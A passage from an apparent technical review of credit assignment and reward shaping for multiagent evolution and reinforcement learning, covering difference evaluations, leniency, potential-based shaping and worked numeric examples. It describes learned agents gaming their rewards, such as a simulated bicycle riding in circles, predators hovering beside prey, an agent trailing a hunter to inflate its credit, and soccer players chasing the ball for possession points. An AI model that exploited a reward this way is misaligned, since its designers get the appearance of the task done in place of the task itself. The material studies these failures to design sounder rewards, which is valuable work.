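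The limit is probably even tighter for pursuit. If a catch requires predators on opposite sides of the prey, imaginary copies of a predator on the west side don't help, because they are on the west side too. An imaginary partner on the east side would help, but a designer who specifies one has already worked out part of the formation.

D++ also lacks D's guarantee that agent i can raise its reward only by raising the team's score, because the imaginary team contains copies of agent i. Suppose a team has five predators. Two can catch a small prey, worth 10 points, but a large prey, worth 60 points, takes six. If the program allows five copies, a predator that waits alone next to the large prey gets 60/5 = 12, more than the 10 it would get for helping to catch a small one, even though the team can never catch the large one.

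Zerbel and Tumer discuss a less extreme case, in which agents have to watch every side of a structure. An agent at a six-sided structure is rewarded as if imaginary partners were helping it, although five real ones are unlikely to learn to join it. They add a supervisor outside the team, who can replace the imaginary partners with ones that do nothing and so cut the reward to zero. They report that teams with such a supervisor settled on the desired behaviour more reliably. The supervisor needs to know which joint actions are worth pursuing, but not what each agent should do.

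### Good strategies with the wrong partners

Even a perfect measure of an agent's contribution applies only to the team in which it was measured. Suppose predators hunt in pairs, and each is either a chaser or a pincer player. A chaser runs down slow prey alone and always earns 5. A pincer player waits for a partner to close in on faster prey from the other side. Two pincer players earn 10 each, but a pincer player paired with a chaser earns 0.

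If a fraction p of the possible partners play pincer, a pincer player earns 10p on average and a chaser earns 5, so pincer earns less whenever fewer than half the partners play it. A new strategy is always rare at first, so selection removes pincer before it can spread, although a population of pincer players would earn twice as much as a population of chasers. Testing each predator with more partners and averaging doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate estimate of 10p.

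Scoring each predator by its best result instead of its average changes the outcome. With k randomly chosen partners, a pincer player scores 10 unless all k are chasers, so its expected score is 10 × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]. A chaser still scores 5.

| Partners tried | Pincer's expected score when 10% play pincer | Share of pincer players needed to match a chaser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 29% |
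| 5 | 4.1 | 13% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7% |

Colby and Tumer call this leniency and credit the idea to Panait and colleagues. Leniency removes the penalty for failures caused by the partner, but also for those caused by the agent itself. If starting positions vary, a poor predator that succeeds by luck in one trial out of ten has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials, and one success is enough to give it the same score as a predator that succeeds every time. Leniency can also favor an agent that works very well with one rare partner and badly with everyone else, which is little use unless the final team includes that partner.

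One way to limit the risk is to be lenient only at the start. Colby and Tumer began with ten sets of partners and removed one set every 200 generations. In the example, pincer players need leniency only while they are rare, because they also win on average once they make up more than half the population.

Difference evaluations do not remove the problem. The pair's total, G, is 20 for two pincer players, 10 for two chasers and 5 for a mixed pair. A pincer player's D is 20 with another pincer player and 0 with a chaser, while a chaser's D is always 5. Pincer now wins when p is above a quarter rather than a half, because each pincer player gets credit for making its partner's catch possible.

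Team fitness gives the same threshold. On average, a pincer player's team earns 5 + 15p and a chaser's team earns 10 − 5p, and these are equal at p = 0.25. The guarantee implies this, because D and G always agree on which strategy is better with a given partner, so they also agree on average over the same mixture of partners. D varies less than team fitness for chasers but more for pincer players. A chaser's D is 5 with either partner, while its team earns 5 or 10. A pincer player's D is 0 or 20, while its team earns 5 or 20.

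In *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby and Tumer later derived conditions under which D makes agents more likely to choose the best actions. They noted that no earlier theoretical work had derived such conditions, although D had performed very well in many experiments.

### Learning from the best team so far

In their 2012 study, Colby and Tumer combined D with a "hall of fame", an idea they adapted from competitive coevolution. The program saves a team whenever it beats every team saved before. It then scores each candidate twice, once in the team it was drawn into and once in place of the corresponding member of the best saved team:

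Fᵢ = αDᵢ + (1 − α)[G(best team with i swapped in) − G(best team)].

They set α to 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight.

In the pincer example, suppose two pincer players have met at least once, so the best saved team has a score of 20. If 10 percent of partners play pincer, a pincer player's average D is 2. Swapping that player into the saved team doesn't change its score, so the player's fitness is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. A chaser has a D of 5, but swapping it in cuts the saved team's score from 20 to 5, so its fitness is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 15 = −5. Pincer players now have higher fitness than chasers, even when pincer players are rare.

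This depends on the saved team being good rather than lucky. A team that happened to start around its prey could set a record that no later team beats, and every candidate would then have to work well with those partners. Colby and Tumer largely avoided this because their agents started from the same place every time.

They compared four versions of cooperative coevolution: team fitness, D, D with leniency, and D with the hall of fame. Teams had between 10 and 100 agents, each with its own population of neural networks. Each population had 200 networks in the smallest teams and 25 in the largest. Evolution ran for 3,000 generations.

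One test was the task of spreading out, in which all agents started in the centre and had ten steps to move. In the other, rovers on a plane of 10 by 10 units had 25 steps to observe points of interest, and there were as many points as rovers. Each observation was worth the point's value divided by the square of the rover's distance from it, and only the closest rover to each point counted.

Suppose a point in the second test has a value of 10, the closest rover is 1 unit away and the next closest is 2 units away. The observation is worth 10/1 = 10. Without the closest rover it would have been worth 10/4 = 2.5, so the closest rover's D for this point is 7.5 and the other rover's is 0. A rover that is not the closest to any point gets a D of 0 for that time step, which encourages the rovers to spread out over different points.

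All three versions with D did better than team fitness in both tests. D improved the team's performance by up to 50 percent, and the full method with the hall of fame improved it by up to 75 percent. On average, the full method did 48.7 percent better than team fitness, and its lead grew with team size. Leniency added almost nothing to D in teams of ten that had to spread out, but it helped in larger teams. This makes sense because both reduce partners' influence on an agent's score, and each agent has more partners in a larger team.

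The experiments give good evidence that D helps in large teams, because Colby and Tumer repeated the first task 100 times and the second 50 times. The hall of fame's contribution is less clear, because no version combined it with team fitness, so we can't tell whether it needs D to work. Comparing the versions by generation also favors those that do more testing in each one. The lenient version at first tried each agent with ten sets of partners, and the hall of fame requires an extra evaluation for each candidate.

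The journal version, *Fitness Function Shaping in Multiagent Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, addresses the objection about the amount of computation required. It repeats the figures of 50 and 75 percent and adds an analysis of performance relative to computation used. By that measure, the full method did better than any other method tested.

In both tasks, however, one agent can make a useful observation alone, without waiting for another. In a hard pursuit, a predator whose work helps the team only if a partner arrives would get a D of 0 until that happened, so gains of this size may not carry over.

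Fitting agents to one excellent team is also a mistake if they will later work with others. For that situation, Cook and Tumer developed a shaped fitness that a program can combine across several teams, in *Fitness Shaping For Multiple Teams*. In the pincer example, combining results from many partners would favor chasers while pincer players are rare. That makes sense if the predators cannot pick their partners, but not if the designer can put two pincer players together.

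### Credit for indirect help

The program can find out what a team would have scored without one of its members by deleting that member from the record of the trial or by running the trial again without it. The choice makes a large difference to the reward for a predator whose job is to drive prey towards its teammates.

Suppose a driver turns the prey around, and the prey runs into a blocker. If the program deletes the driver from the record of the hunt, the prey still turns around and the blocker catches it. The team's score stays the same, so the driver's D is 0. If the program reruns the hunt without the driver, the prey may keep going and escape, in which case the driver gets credit for the catch.

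*Indirect Credit Assignment in a Multiagent System* (Gonzalez, Viswanathan and Tumer, 2024) demonstrated the first outcome with simulated shepherds. Ten shepherds had 200 steps to guide ten sheep to ten points on a map. The sheep followed fixed flocking rules, and the team's score depended only on how close the nearest sheep was to each point at the end. Deleting a shepherd from the final positions never changed this score, so every shepherd had a D of 0 and teams bred on D learned nothing.

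The team's score can also rise in this case while D stays the same. A better shepherd moves its sheep closer to the points, but the sheep's new positions appear in both terms, so the improvement cancels out. The guarantee holds only if the other agents' behaviour doesn't depend on what agent i does.

Gonzalez and colleagues' solution, D-Indirect, deletes an agent together with every agent it influenced:

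D-Indirectᵢ = G(z) − G(z without the agents in Fᵢ),

where Fᵢ contains agent i and the agents under its influence. In the experiment, a shepherd's set contained the sheep that had stayed closest to that shepherd. If those sheep ended up near points that no other sheep had reached, deleting them lowered the team's score, and the shepherd got the difference as credit.

Each shepherd evolved in its own population of 50 neural networks for 500 generations, and the researchers ran each method 20 times. D-Indirect learned much faster than team fitness and produced better teams. Team fitness still worked to some extent, because G rises when a shepherd does its job, even though it also depends on nine randomly assigned team-mates.

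D-Indirect's weak point is its rule for deciding who influenced whom. Suppose a team makes ten catches, six of them by one hunter. A predator that contributes nothing gets 0 if it stays away. But if the rule is based on distance, the predator can trail the hunter closely enough to count as an influence. D-Indirect then removes both agents when calculating the predator's reward and gives it 6, although the team still makes ten catches.

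Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer (2025), in *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*, argue that D-Indirect keeps its guarantee no matter how the program chooses the set, as long as the set always includes agent i. But their derivation treats the set as fixed while agent i changes its behaviour. The useless predator in the example gains by changing who is in its set, so the guarantee does not cover this case.

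The same paper says that difference rewards normally work by deletion because rerunning the trial would break the guarantee. That reason is doubtful for a complete rerun from the same starting positions, since agent i takes no part in it and so cannot affect the result. The practical objections to rerunning are stronger. A team of four needs five hunts instead of one to score all its members, and if the prey sometimes moves at random, the hunts with and without a predator may differ by chance even when that predator contributed nothing.

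The paper mainly aims to replace hand-written rules for influence with a measurement. This would compare how a team-mate acts after a particular action of agent i with how the team-mate acts on average over all the actions agent i might have taken. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the standard measure of the gap between two such sets of probabilities. Suppose a rover moves in each of four directions a quarter of the time on average, but after a drone moves north, it moves north 90 percent of the time and splits the other 10 percent equally. The divergence is then about 0.95. If the rover ignores the drone, the divergence is 0. An agent would count as an influence when the divergence exceeded a threshold.

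Gonzalez and colleagues tested the underlying idea on a rover that could not detect its target and a drone that could. They placed the target 10 units from the start and ran 50 trials with the drone moving freely and 50 with it frozen. The free drone led the rover to the target every time. When the drone was frozen, the rover stayed near the start and moved back and forth between four positions.

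This shows that the drone influenced the rover, but the researchers had already trained the pair using a distance rule for influence and had not yet trained a team with the new measurement. They also point out that influence alone is a poor reward, because some influence harms the team and because agents that still act at random can appear to influence each other. Gonzalez, Thakar and Tumer (2025) have since worked on the same problem for coevolving agents.

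Measuring influence on team-mates would still miss some of what happens in a hunt, because a driver may affect only the prey. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* (2024) divides the effect of an action into the part that passes through other agents' later actions and the part that passes through changes in the environment. Prey that follows fixed rules is part of the environment, so if a predator turned the prey without affecting its team-mates' decisions, all of its effect would pass through the environment.

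### Estimating the missing score

All these methods need a team score for something that didn't happen. This score is easy to compute in a simulation with a known formula for G, such as the rover task, where the program only has to find the next closest rover. It is much harder to get when scores come from an outside source, such as customers rating a delivery service, or when no one can observe the whole team. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) notes that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state.

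A common answer is to learn an estimate of the score. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, show that an agent can use a local estimate of the team's score to calculate its own D. In outline, the agent collects examples of its own situations and actions together with the scores that followed, and fits a function Ĝ to them. Its estimated contribution is then

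D̂ᵢ = Ĝ(situation, actual action) − Ĝ(situation, default action).

No one has to supply a formula for G or rerun the trial. But the estimate may be poor for the default action if the agent has rarely taken it. Errors also matter more under selection than in a single prediction, because genomes whose contributions the function overestimates will have more offspring. *Learning Aligned Local Evaluations For Better Credit Assignment In Cooperative Coevolution* (Cook and Tumer, 2024) addresses this combination of learned evaluations and coevolution, and aims to keep the local evaluation aligned with the team's score.

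Reinforcement learning researchers have also tried to learn how to divide the team's reward without calculating any missing score. Value-decomposition networks learn a value for each agent and add these values to estimate the team's value. But a sum cannot represent the hunt that takes two predators. The total must be 0 when neither predator is next to the prey and 0 when only one is, so neither predator's value can change when it arrives. The total must then also be 0 when both are there, although the true score is 1. This is another form of the tight-coupling problem, because no fixed individual value can describe a contribution that depends on a partner.

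More recent methods estimate which agents depend on each other. *Assigning Credit With Partial Reward Decoupling In Multi-agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kapoor, Freed and Choset, 2024) uses a learned attention mechanism, a part of the neural network that gives different weights to different inputs, to estimate which team-mates are relevant to an agent's credit. If two pairs of predators hunt on opposite sides of a large map, leaving the other pair's successes out of an agent's reward removes noise without losing any useful information. But if the mechanism wrongly leaves out a distant blocker, the driver will get no credit for the blocker's catches.

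Difference evaluations have also been applied to teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats a shared reward as a cause of free riding. It estimates what each model adds by constructing alternative versions of the team's work, and trains that model on the estimate. The hunt that takes two suggests how such estimates can go wrong. If two models independently reach the same correct answer, the team still has the answer when either is removed, so a simple difference gives both zero credit. If each model finds one of two steps that a proof needs, removing either destroys the result, so each gets full credit.

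## When does a reward for partial progress change which strategy wins?

A predator waiting beside the prey may receive no reward from a difference evaluation until a partner arrives, so designers often add a shaping term, which rewards partial progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014), the program received an extra reward for every time step the bicycle stayed balanced, and it learned to ride in circles instead of going to the goal.

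The case is often told with a different reward, which gives points for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. Circling is rewarded in both versions. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, each metre of approach earns 1 point, and the bicycle rides in a circle 40 metres across. It gets about 40 metres closer to the goal on half of each lap and moves the same distance away on the other half. With no penalty, each lap earns about 40 points, so 25 laps earn about as much as riding to the goal. If each metre ridden away from the goal subtracted 1 point, a lap would earn nothing.

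### Paying for a difference in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer first writes a potential function, Φ, which gives a number to every state of the task. In a hunt, a state could be the positions of all the predators and the prey. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

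F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. The theorem says that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. If Φ is minus the distance to the prey and γ is 1, moving from distance 10 to distance 9 earns 1 point and moving back costs 1 point.

Without discounting, an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A earns

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0.

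Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) introduce the theorem through the requirement that a closed loop should earn no net shaping reward. The bonus for staying balanced violates this requirement because every step of a lap adds reward and none subtracts it.

To see why the best policies stay the same, add up the shaping rewards over a task that never ends, with γ below 1:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

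The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens with every later state. If the potentials have a limit, only the potential of the starting state remains, which no action can change. Every strategy's total shifts by the same amount, so their entire ranking stays the same.

Discounting can produce a reward for standing still without giving that strategy an advantage. With Φ equal to minus the distance and γ = 0.99, a predator that stands still 50 squares from the prey earns −49.5 + 50 = 0.5 points at every step. Over an endless task, the discounted total of these rewards is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. A predator that runs to the prey and stays there earns the same total.

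*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that an extra reward for moving between states is safe in general only if it is a difference in potential. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't rule out that any other form will make a worse policy the best one, though it may be harmless in a particular hunt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

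Many pursuit tasks reward predators for being near the prey, and this reward is not a difference in potential. Suppose a predator earns 10 − d points at every step, where d is its distance from the prey, and a catch earns 100 points and ends the trial. A predator at distance 1 with 100 steps left earns 100 points by catching the prey at once, but 900 by staying at distance 1 until time runs out.

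A reward of −d has the opposite effect, because an agent that waits loses 1 point per step. The two rewards differ only by a constant 10 points per step, which would not affect the ranking of strategies if all trials lasted equally long. The distance penalty in *M²GRPO* works this way, so its pursuers lose points by delaying a catch.

### The last state of a trial

A simulated hunt has to stop at some point, and the cancellation then leaves a second term. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the shaping rewards in a trial of T steps add up to

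γᵀΦ(sₑ) − Φ(s₀),

where sₑ is the state in which the trial ends. That state depends on what the agent did, so its potential can change which strategy is best.

In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in either of two states. One gives 100 points and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no points and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, it gets 110 points for the valuable ending and 1,000 for the worthless one. With discounting, it still prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

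The remedy is to count the potential of the last state as zero. If the trial stops after a fixed number of steps, any state can be the last, so the program has to set the potential to zero wherever the trial stops and keep the same state's normal potential in trials that continue. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling only the final shaping reward, but the problem remains because the state before the end can have the same misleading potential. Without discounting, any constant works if it is the same for every final state.

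With Φ equal to minus the distance and γ = 1, the total shaping reward is d₀ − dₑ, which is the progress bonus Yong and Miikkulainen gave for failed hunts. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this bonus, even though it looks like a potential-based reward, because its final potential is −dₑ instead of zero.

To restore the guarantee, the program would need one extra payment at the end of the trial to bring the potential up to zero. That payment equals the remaining distance. For predators that start 50 squares from the prey, the sums are:

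| Final distance | Points for distance gained | Payment at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | −20 | 70 | 50 |

### Why evolution gets no guidance from an invariant bonus

Grześ deals with reinforcement learning and planning, but his sum also applies to evolution. An evolutionary algorithm uses only the total score. If a shaping term meets the strict condition that the final potential is zero, every strategy that starts from the same position gets the same bonus. The bonus then doesn't change how the genomes rank, so it gives selection no guidance. For example, a hundred genomes that catch nothing remain tied.

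A reward for partial progress can make selection worse. Under roulette-wheel selection, adding a bonus of 50 to scores of 20 and 10 raises them to 70 and 60, so the better genome is only 17 percent more likely to become a parent, instead of twice as likely. If the genomes start at different distances from the goal, the bonus also varies with starting position, which adds luck to the scores under any selection method.

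Reinforcement learners benefit from the same bonus because they receive it step by step. A predator that moves closer gets a point at once and can reinforce that move, long before the reward at the end evens out the totals. Some learners keep Q-values, estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial Q-values include the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards instead.

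The potential therefore works as an initial guess, which experience can correct. An evolved network has no table of estimates to fill in. The nearest equivalent in evolution would be to start with genomes that already approach the prey, without changing the fitness function.

A bonus for partial progress can guide selection only if it changes how some genomes rank, but it need not change which one ranks first. For example, a bonus that only breaks ties between teams with equal numbers of catches lets selection favor progress in early generations, while a team with more catches still ranks above one with fewer. Yong and Miikkulainen's formula works this way only within a single trial.

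### Hovering beside the prey

When the program averages scores over several trials, the catch rate a team needs to outrank one that never catches the prey depends on how far from the prey the predators start and finish. Suppose they start every trial 50 squares away, the average distance on Yong and Miikkulainen's board when the prey is placed at random. A team that finishes every trial one square from the prey scores (50 − 1)/10 = 4.9 each time.

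A second team catches the prey in 20 percent of trials and ends the others as far from the prey as it started. If the whole team finishes on the prey's square, a catch scores 200/10 = 20, so this team averages 0.2 × 20 = 4.0 and ranks below the hovering team, which averages 4.9. The two teams tie when the second team's catch rate reaches 4.9/20, or 24.5 percent.

The break-even rate depends on where the trials start and on how the hunts end.

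| Hunting conditions | Catch rate needed to match hovering |
|---|---|
| Start at 50, whole team on the prey's square after a catch, no ground gained in failed hunts | 24.5% |
| The same, but the team is 20 squares away on average after a catch | 27.2% |
| The same as the first row, but failed hunts end 25 squares from the prey | 13.7% |
| The same as the first row, but trials start at 20 | 9.5% |
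| The same as the first row, but trials start at 80 | 39.5% |

Hovering earns more when the predators start farther from the prey, because they collect points for all the ground they cover. A catching team also scores better if it gets close to the prey in the hunts it fails. This puts a team with a blocker at a disadvantage, because the blocker may end a failed hunt far from the prey.

Setting the final potential to zero would rank the catching team first. When d₀ is 50, a catch in Yong and Miikkulainen's formula scores 15 points more than a failed hunt with the same final distance. If the program keeps those 15 points but also credits each team for the remaining distance at the end of every trial, every team receives 5 points for progress, whatever it does.

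| Team | Average with the usual formula | Average with a final potential of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers at distance 1, never catches | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Gains no ground, never catches | 0 | 5.0 |
| Catches in 20% of trials, otherwise gains no ground | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The corrected score ranks the catching team above the hovering team, but it no longer distinguishes the hovering team from one that makes no progress. If no team in the first generation makes a catch, selection has no other distinction to use.

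A larger reward for catching lowers the break-even rate without removing this distinction. If a catch scored 50 instead of 20, the second team would need to succeed in only 9.8 percent of trials, and with 100 it would need 4.9 percent. Under rank selection, teams that catch nothing would still be ordered by their distances. But a larger reward also makes a lucky catch count for more. With 100 points per catch and six trials, one accidental catch adds almost 17 points to a team's average, while a team without a catch always scores below 10. The lucky team would therefore outrank every team that had learned to approach the prey reliably but never caught it.

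Whether hovering appears depends on how hard the last step is. Yong and Miikkulainen's predators learned to catch the prey, probably in part because their training began with stationary prey. A predator that can get within one square of stationary prey can usually take one more step and catch it, so hovering had little chance to become established. Chen and Gao's wheeled robots had more trouble with the last step, and they tended to hover under a similar score.

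### Shaping rewards for several agents

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for one may depend on what the others do. Researchers therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that adding potential-based rewards doesn't change the set of equilibria. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, these rewards change an agent's total by the same amount whichever policy it follows, so its best policy stays the same.

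Grześ notes that Lu and colleagues extended the result to agents with different potential functions. So a designer could reward one predator for approaching the prey and another for getting ahead of it, without adding or removing any equilibria.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a simple game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe path, which earns 9 points, and a risky one, where each agent picks a or b. They earn 10 points if their picks match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe path is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky path when both agents pick a or both pick b. Taking the risky path and picking different letters is not, because the first agent could do better by switching to the safe path.

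Devlin and Kudenko trained Q-learners on this game for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times. Some learners received no extra reward, some had a potential that encouraged matching, and some had one that encouraged mismatching. Another group received an ordinary bonus of 30 points for each mismatch and smaller bonuses for reaching earlier states.

| Extra reward | Where the agents settled |
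|---|---|
| None | Matching on the risky path 72% of the time |
| Potential that encourages matching | Matching on the risky path 100% of the time |
| Potential that encourages mismatching | The safe path; matching fell to 0% |
| Ordinary bonus for mismatching | Mismatching on the risky path |

The agents with the misleading potential did not settle on mismatching, even though the potential favored it. The potential probably led them to mismatch often in early episodes, and they learned from the losses to avoid the risky path before they had learned to match. The ordinary bonus changed the game itself by making a mismatch worth 30 − 10 = 20 points, more than the 10 points for a match.

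The extra rewards also affected how quickly agents settled on a strategy. Agents with the misleading potential settled on the safe path after about 10,000 episodes, while agents without shaping took 29,000 episodes to settle. Agents with the helpful potential were more likely to match after 2,000 episodes than unshaped agents were at any point.

The guarantee again depends on how an episode ends. Devlin and Kudenko's agents made three moves per episode, and the last move returned them to the starting state, so the shaping rewards cancelled out. Grześ considers the same game stopped after two moves. If the mismatch state has a potential of M and every other state has 0, a mismatch earns M − 10. When M exceeds 20, mismatching earns more than matching can, so it becomes a new equilibrium.

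The pincer example from difference evaluations has the same structure as this game. Two chasers are in equilibrium because either would earn less by waiting for a partner. Two pincer players are also in equilibrium and earn twice as much. A distance-based potential immediately rewards a predator for running at the prey, so it could lead reinforcement learners to settle on chasing, although the pincer would remain an equilibrium.

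A potential that rewards predators for being on opposite sides of the prey might lead them to the pincer instead. Potentials can describe such formations. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, for example, tested shaping schemes in simulated robot soccer that encouraged players to keep a minimum distance from team-mates or take specific roles.

This steering does not occur with coevolved predators scored on whole trials. If the starting positions are the same and the final potentials are zero, all candidates for a place in the team get the same bonus, whether the potential describes a chase or a pincer.

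### Combining potentials with difference rewards

A difference reward identifies which agent helped, and a potential can tell the agent which way to go before it has helped at all. Devlin and colleagues combined the two for reinforcement learners in 2014. One method, DRiP, adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward:

Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The other, CaP, keeps the team reward G and uses the score that the team would have had without agent i as the potential:

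G + γG(s′ without i) − G(s without i).

CaP needs no hand-written potential and has the same equilibria as the team reward. DRiP preserves only the equilibria of the difference reward. Devlin and colleagues argue that these must differ from the team reward's equilibria in at least some tasks, because a difference reward isn't generally a difference in potential.

They tested both methods on a crowding problem with 100 agents and a beach divided into five sections. A section with x agents is worth x·e^(−x/7), which is highest when x is 7, and the team's score is the sum over the sections. An even spread of 20 per section scores about 5.7. The best arrangement scores about 10.3. It puts 7 agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, which is then worth almost nothing.

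When each agent moved only once, those trained with DRiP reached a stable result 23.8 times faster than those trained with the difference reward alone. But the potential nearly specified the solution, since it assigned each agent to a section and deliberately overcrowded one of them. A less helpful potential, which encouraged agents to go to slightly overcrowded sections, made the final result worse, although DRiP with this potential still did about as well as the team reward with the best potential tested.

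CaP did better than the plain team reward but worse than the team reward with the detailed hand-written potential. When the agents had five moves instead of one, CaP did better than both. This fairly small change in the task made the hand-written potential much less useful, while CaP's potential comes from the team's score and needed no redesign.

In the other test, four agents explored a grid to observe four points of interest near the corners. The potential was an agent's distance from the centre, where the agents started. It encouraged them to spread outwards but gave no information about which point was most valuable. On a 100 by 100 grid where 5 percent of actions failed, agents with plain difference rewards did worse than agents rewarded for their own observations. Adding the potential improved the performance of difference rewards by 196 percent and made DRiP the best method tested.

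This is stronger evidence than the beach result that a modest hint can help, because the beach hint contained most of the solution. Both results come from agents that learned during the trial. At the end of every episode, Devlin and colleagues moved the agents to a state with a potential of zero, which cancelled whatever reward the potential had added. If rewards are undiscounted, as they normally would be in a fitness function, DRiP's total over a trial is the sum of the difference rewards plus a constant set by the starting position. An evolutionary algorithm that used this total as its fitness would therefore rank the genomes exactly as it would with difference rewards alone.

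## Which unintended strategies have evolved teams and other evolved agents found?

Most rewards for partial progress can change which strategy has the highest fitness, and researchers have often discovered this only by watching what evolved. Several of the clearest examples are from simulated soccer, where goals are hard to score at first, so designers are tempted to reward other signs of good play.

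### Players drawn to the ball

*Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97* describes how Luke and a group of students evolved a team for the simulation league of a 1997 robot soccer competition. They used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs instead of lists of numbers. Each genome was a whole team, and its fitness came from one match against another team from the same population.

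At first, the fitness score combined goals with several other measures, including time in possession, the ball's average position and the number of successful passes. Under this score, whole populations converged on very poor play. The most persistent form was "kiddie-soccer", Luke's term for every player running after the ball and trying to kick it into the goal.

Luke doesn't give the weights in this formula, but such a score can rank the losing team above the winners. Suppose a team's fitness is its goal difference plus five times its share of possession. If a team swarms around the ball, has it for 80 percent of a match and loses 2–1, it scores −1 + 4 = 3, while the winners score 1 + 1 = 2.

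Removing everything except goal difference from the fitness function fixed the problem. A few players then began to stay near their own goal, which stopped the long shots that had produced very high scores in early matches. Later teams spread out over the field and passed to one another. The team Luke entered in the competition won its first two matches, both against teams with hand-written strategies.

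The partial rewards may not have been the only cause. Luke also attributes kiddie-soccer's success to weak early defences. If nobody guards the goal, sending every player after the ball wins matches, so the strategy could have spread under a score that counted only goals. The final run took several months, Luke could not repeat it, and he calls his observations anecdotal. These observations make it likely that the simpler score helped, but he ran no controlled comparison of the two formulas.

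The same fix would probably fail in a hard pursuit task, where random teams hardly ever make a catch. Luke's evolving programs had ready-made functions for running to the ball and kicking it at the goal, so even some random teams scored goals often. He could remove the guidance from the fitness function because he had already put so much of it into the programs' building blocks.

For the 1998 competition, by contrast, Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, gave their players only crude routines for reaching and kicking the ball, which evolution could rewrite, and put most of their knowledge of soccer into the score. Each player's score for a match had six parts, and lower scores were better.

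| What the score measured | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Getting closer to the ball | Between 0 and 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball when it is within reach | Between 0 and 0.01 |
| Keeping the ball out of the team's own half | Between 0 and 0.1 |
| Turning and running forward at least once | 1 if the player fails to do so |
| Goals scored by the team | −1 for each, up to 10 |
| Result of the match | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss |

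Andre and Teller wanted each part to outweigh all the parts above it in this table combined, so that the small rewards would stop mattering once a team could score. They mostly succeeded. For a player that has turned and run, the first three parts total at most 0.111, so a single goal outweighs them all. Any win beats any draw, because a 1–0 win scores about 9 and even a 10–10 draw scores about 20.

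There are two small exceptions. A team that loses 11–10 gets 40 − 10 = 30, the same as a team that draws 0–0. The three smallest parts can also outweigh one another, because they vary continuously. Improving a player's kicking by only 5 percent of the available range changes its score by 0.0005, which is less than it would lose by approaching the ball much more slowly. Neither exception gives a team a reason to stop scoring goals.

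Lecture slides from Brown University describe how a soccer robot that earns points for touching the ball can collect more from touches than from scoring. With 0.1 points per touch and 1 point per goal, a player that taps the ball 50 times earns as much as one that scores five goals. A reward for touching the ball is not a difference in potential, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards of this kind.

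Andre and Teller report no player that behaved this way, and their score would have discouraged it. In a longer version of their paper, they explain that a player got full credit for a kick only if the ball rolled just out of kicking range, so standing beside the ball and tapping it would not have earned full credit. A player could still have kicked the ball in useless directions, but it would have gained at most 0.01.

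The teams also had to qualify to face better opponents. A new team had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds, and then against players that stood still and kicked the ball away when it came near. If it succeeded, it played the 1997 champions, and only a team that scored against them entered a tournament with the other teams that had done so. A team that failed at any stage got the worst possible score for all the matches it missed.

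The final team won one match, drew one and lost one at the competition, where 17 other teams placed above it. It drew with the group winner by using an offside trap that had evolved in matches against the 1997 champions. Nobody had planned the trap, but it helped the team do what its designers wanted, so it was not a shortcut.

Capping a partial reward can stop players from collecting it endlessly. In *Evolving Neural Network Controllers for a Team of Self-organizing Robots*, Fehérvári and Elmenreich (2010) gave their soccer teams 20,000 points for a kick and 4 million for a goal, but counted only the first ten kicks, so kicks could earn at most a twentieth of the points for a goal. The cap was meant to prevent teams from passing the ball back and forth for points. Without it, 200 kicks would have been worth as much as a goal. They do not report that any team had used this strategy.

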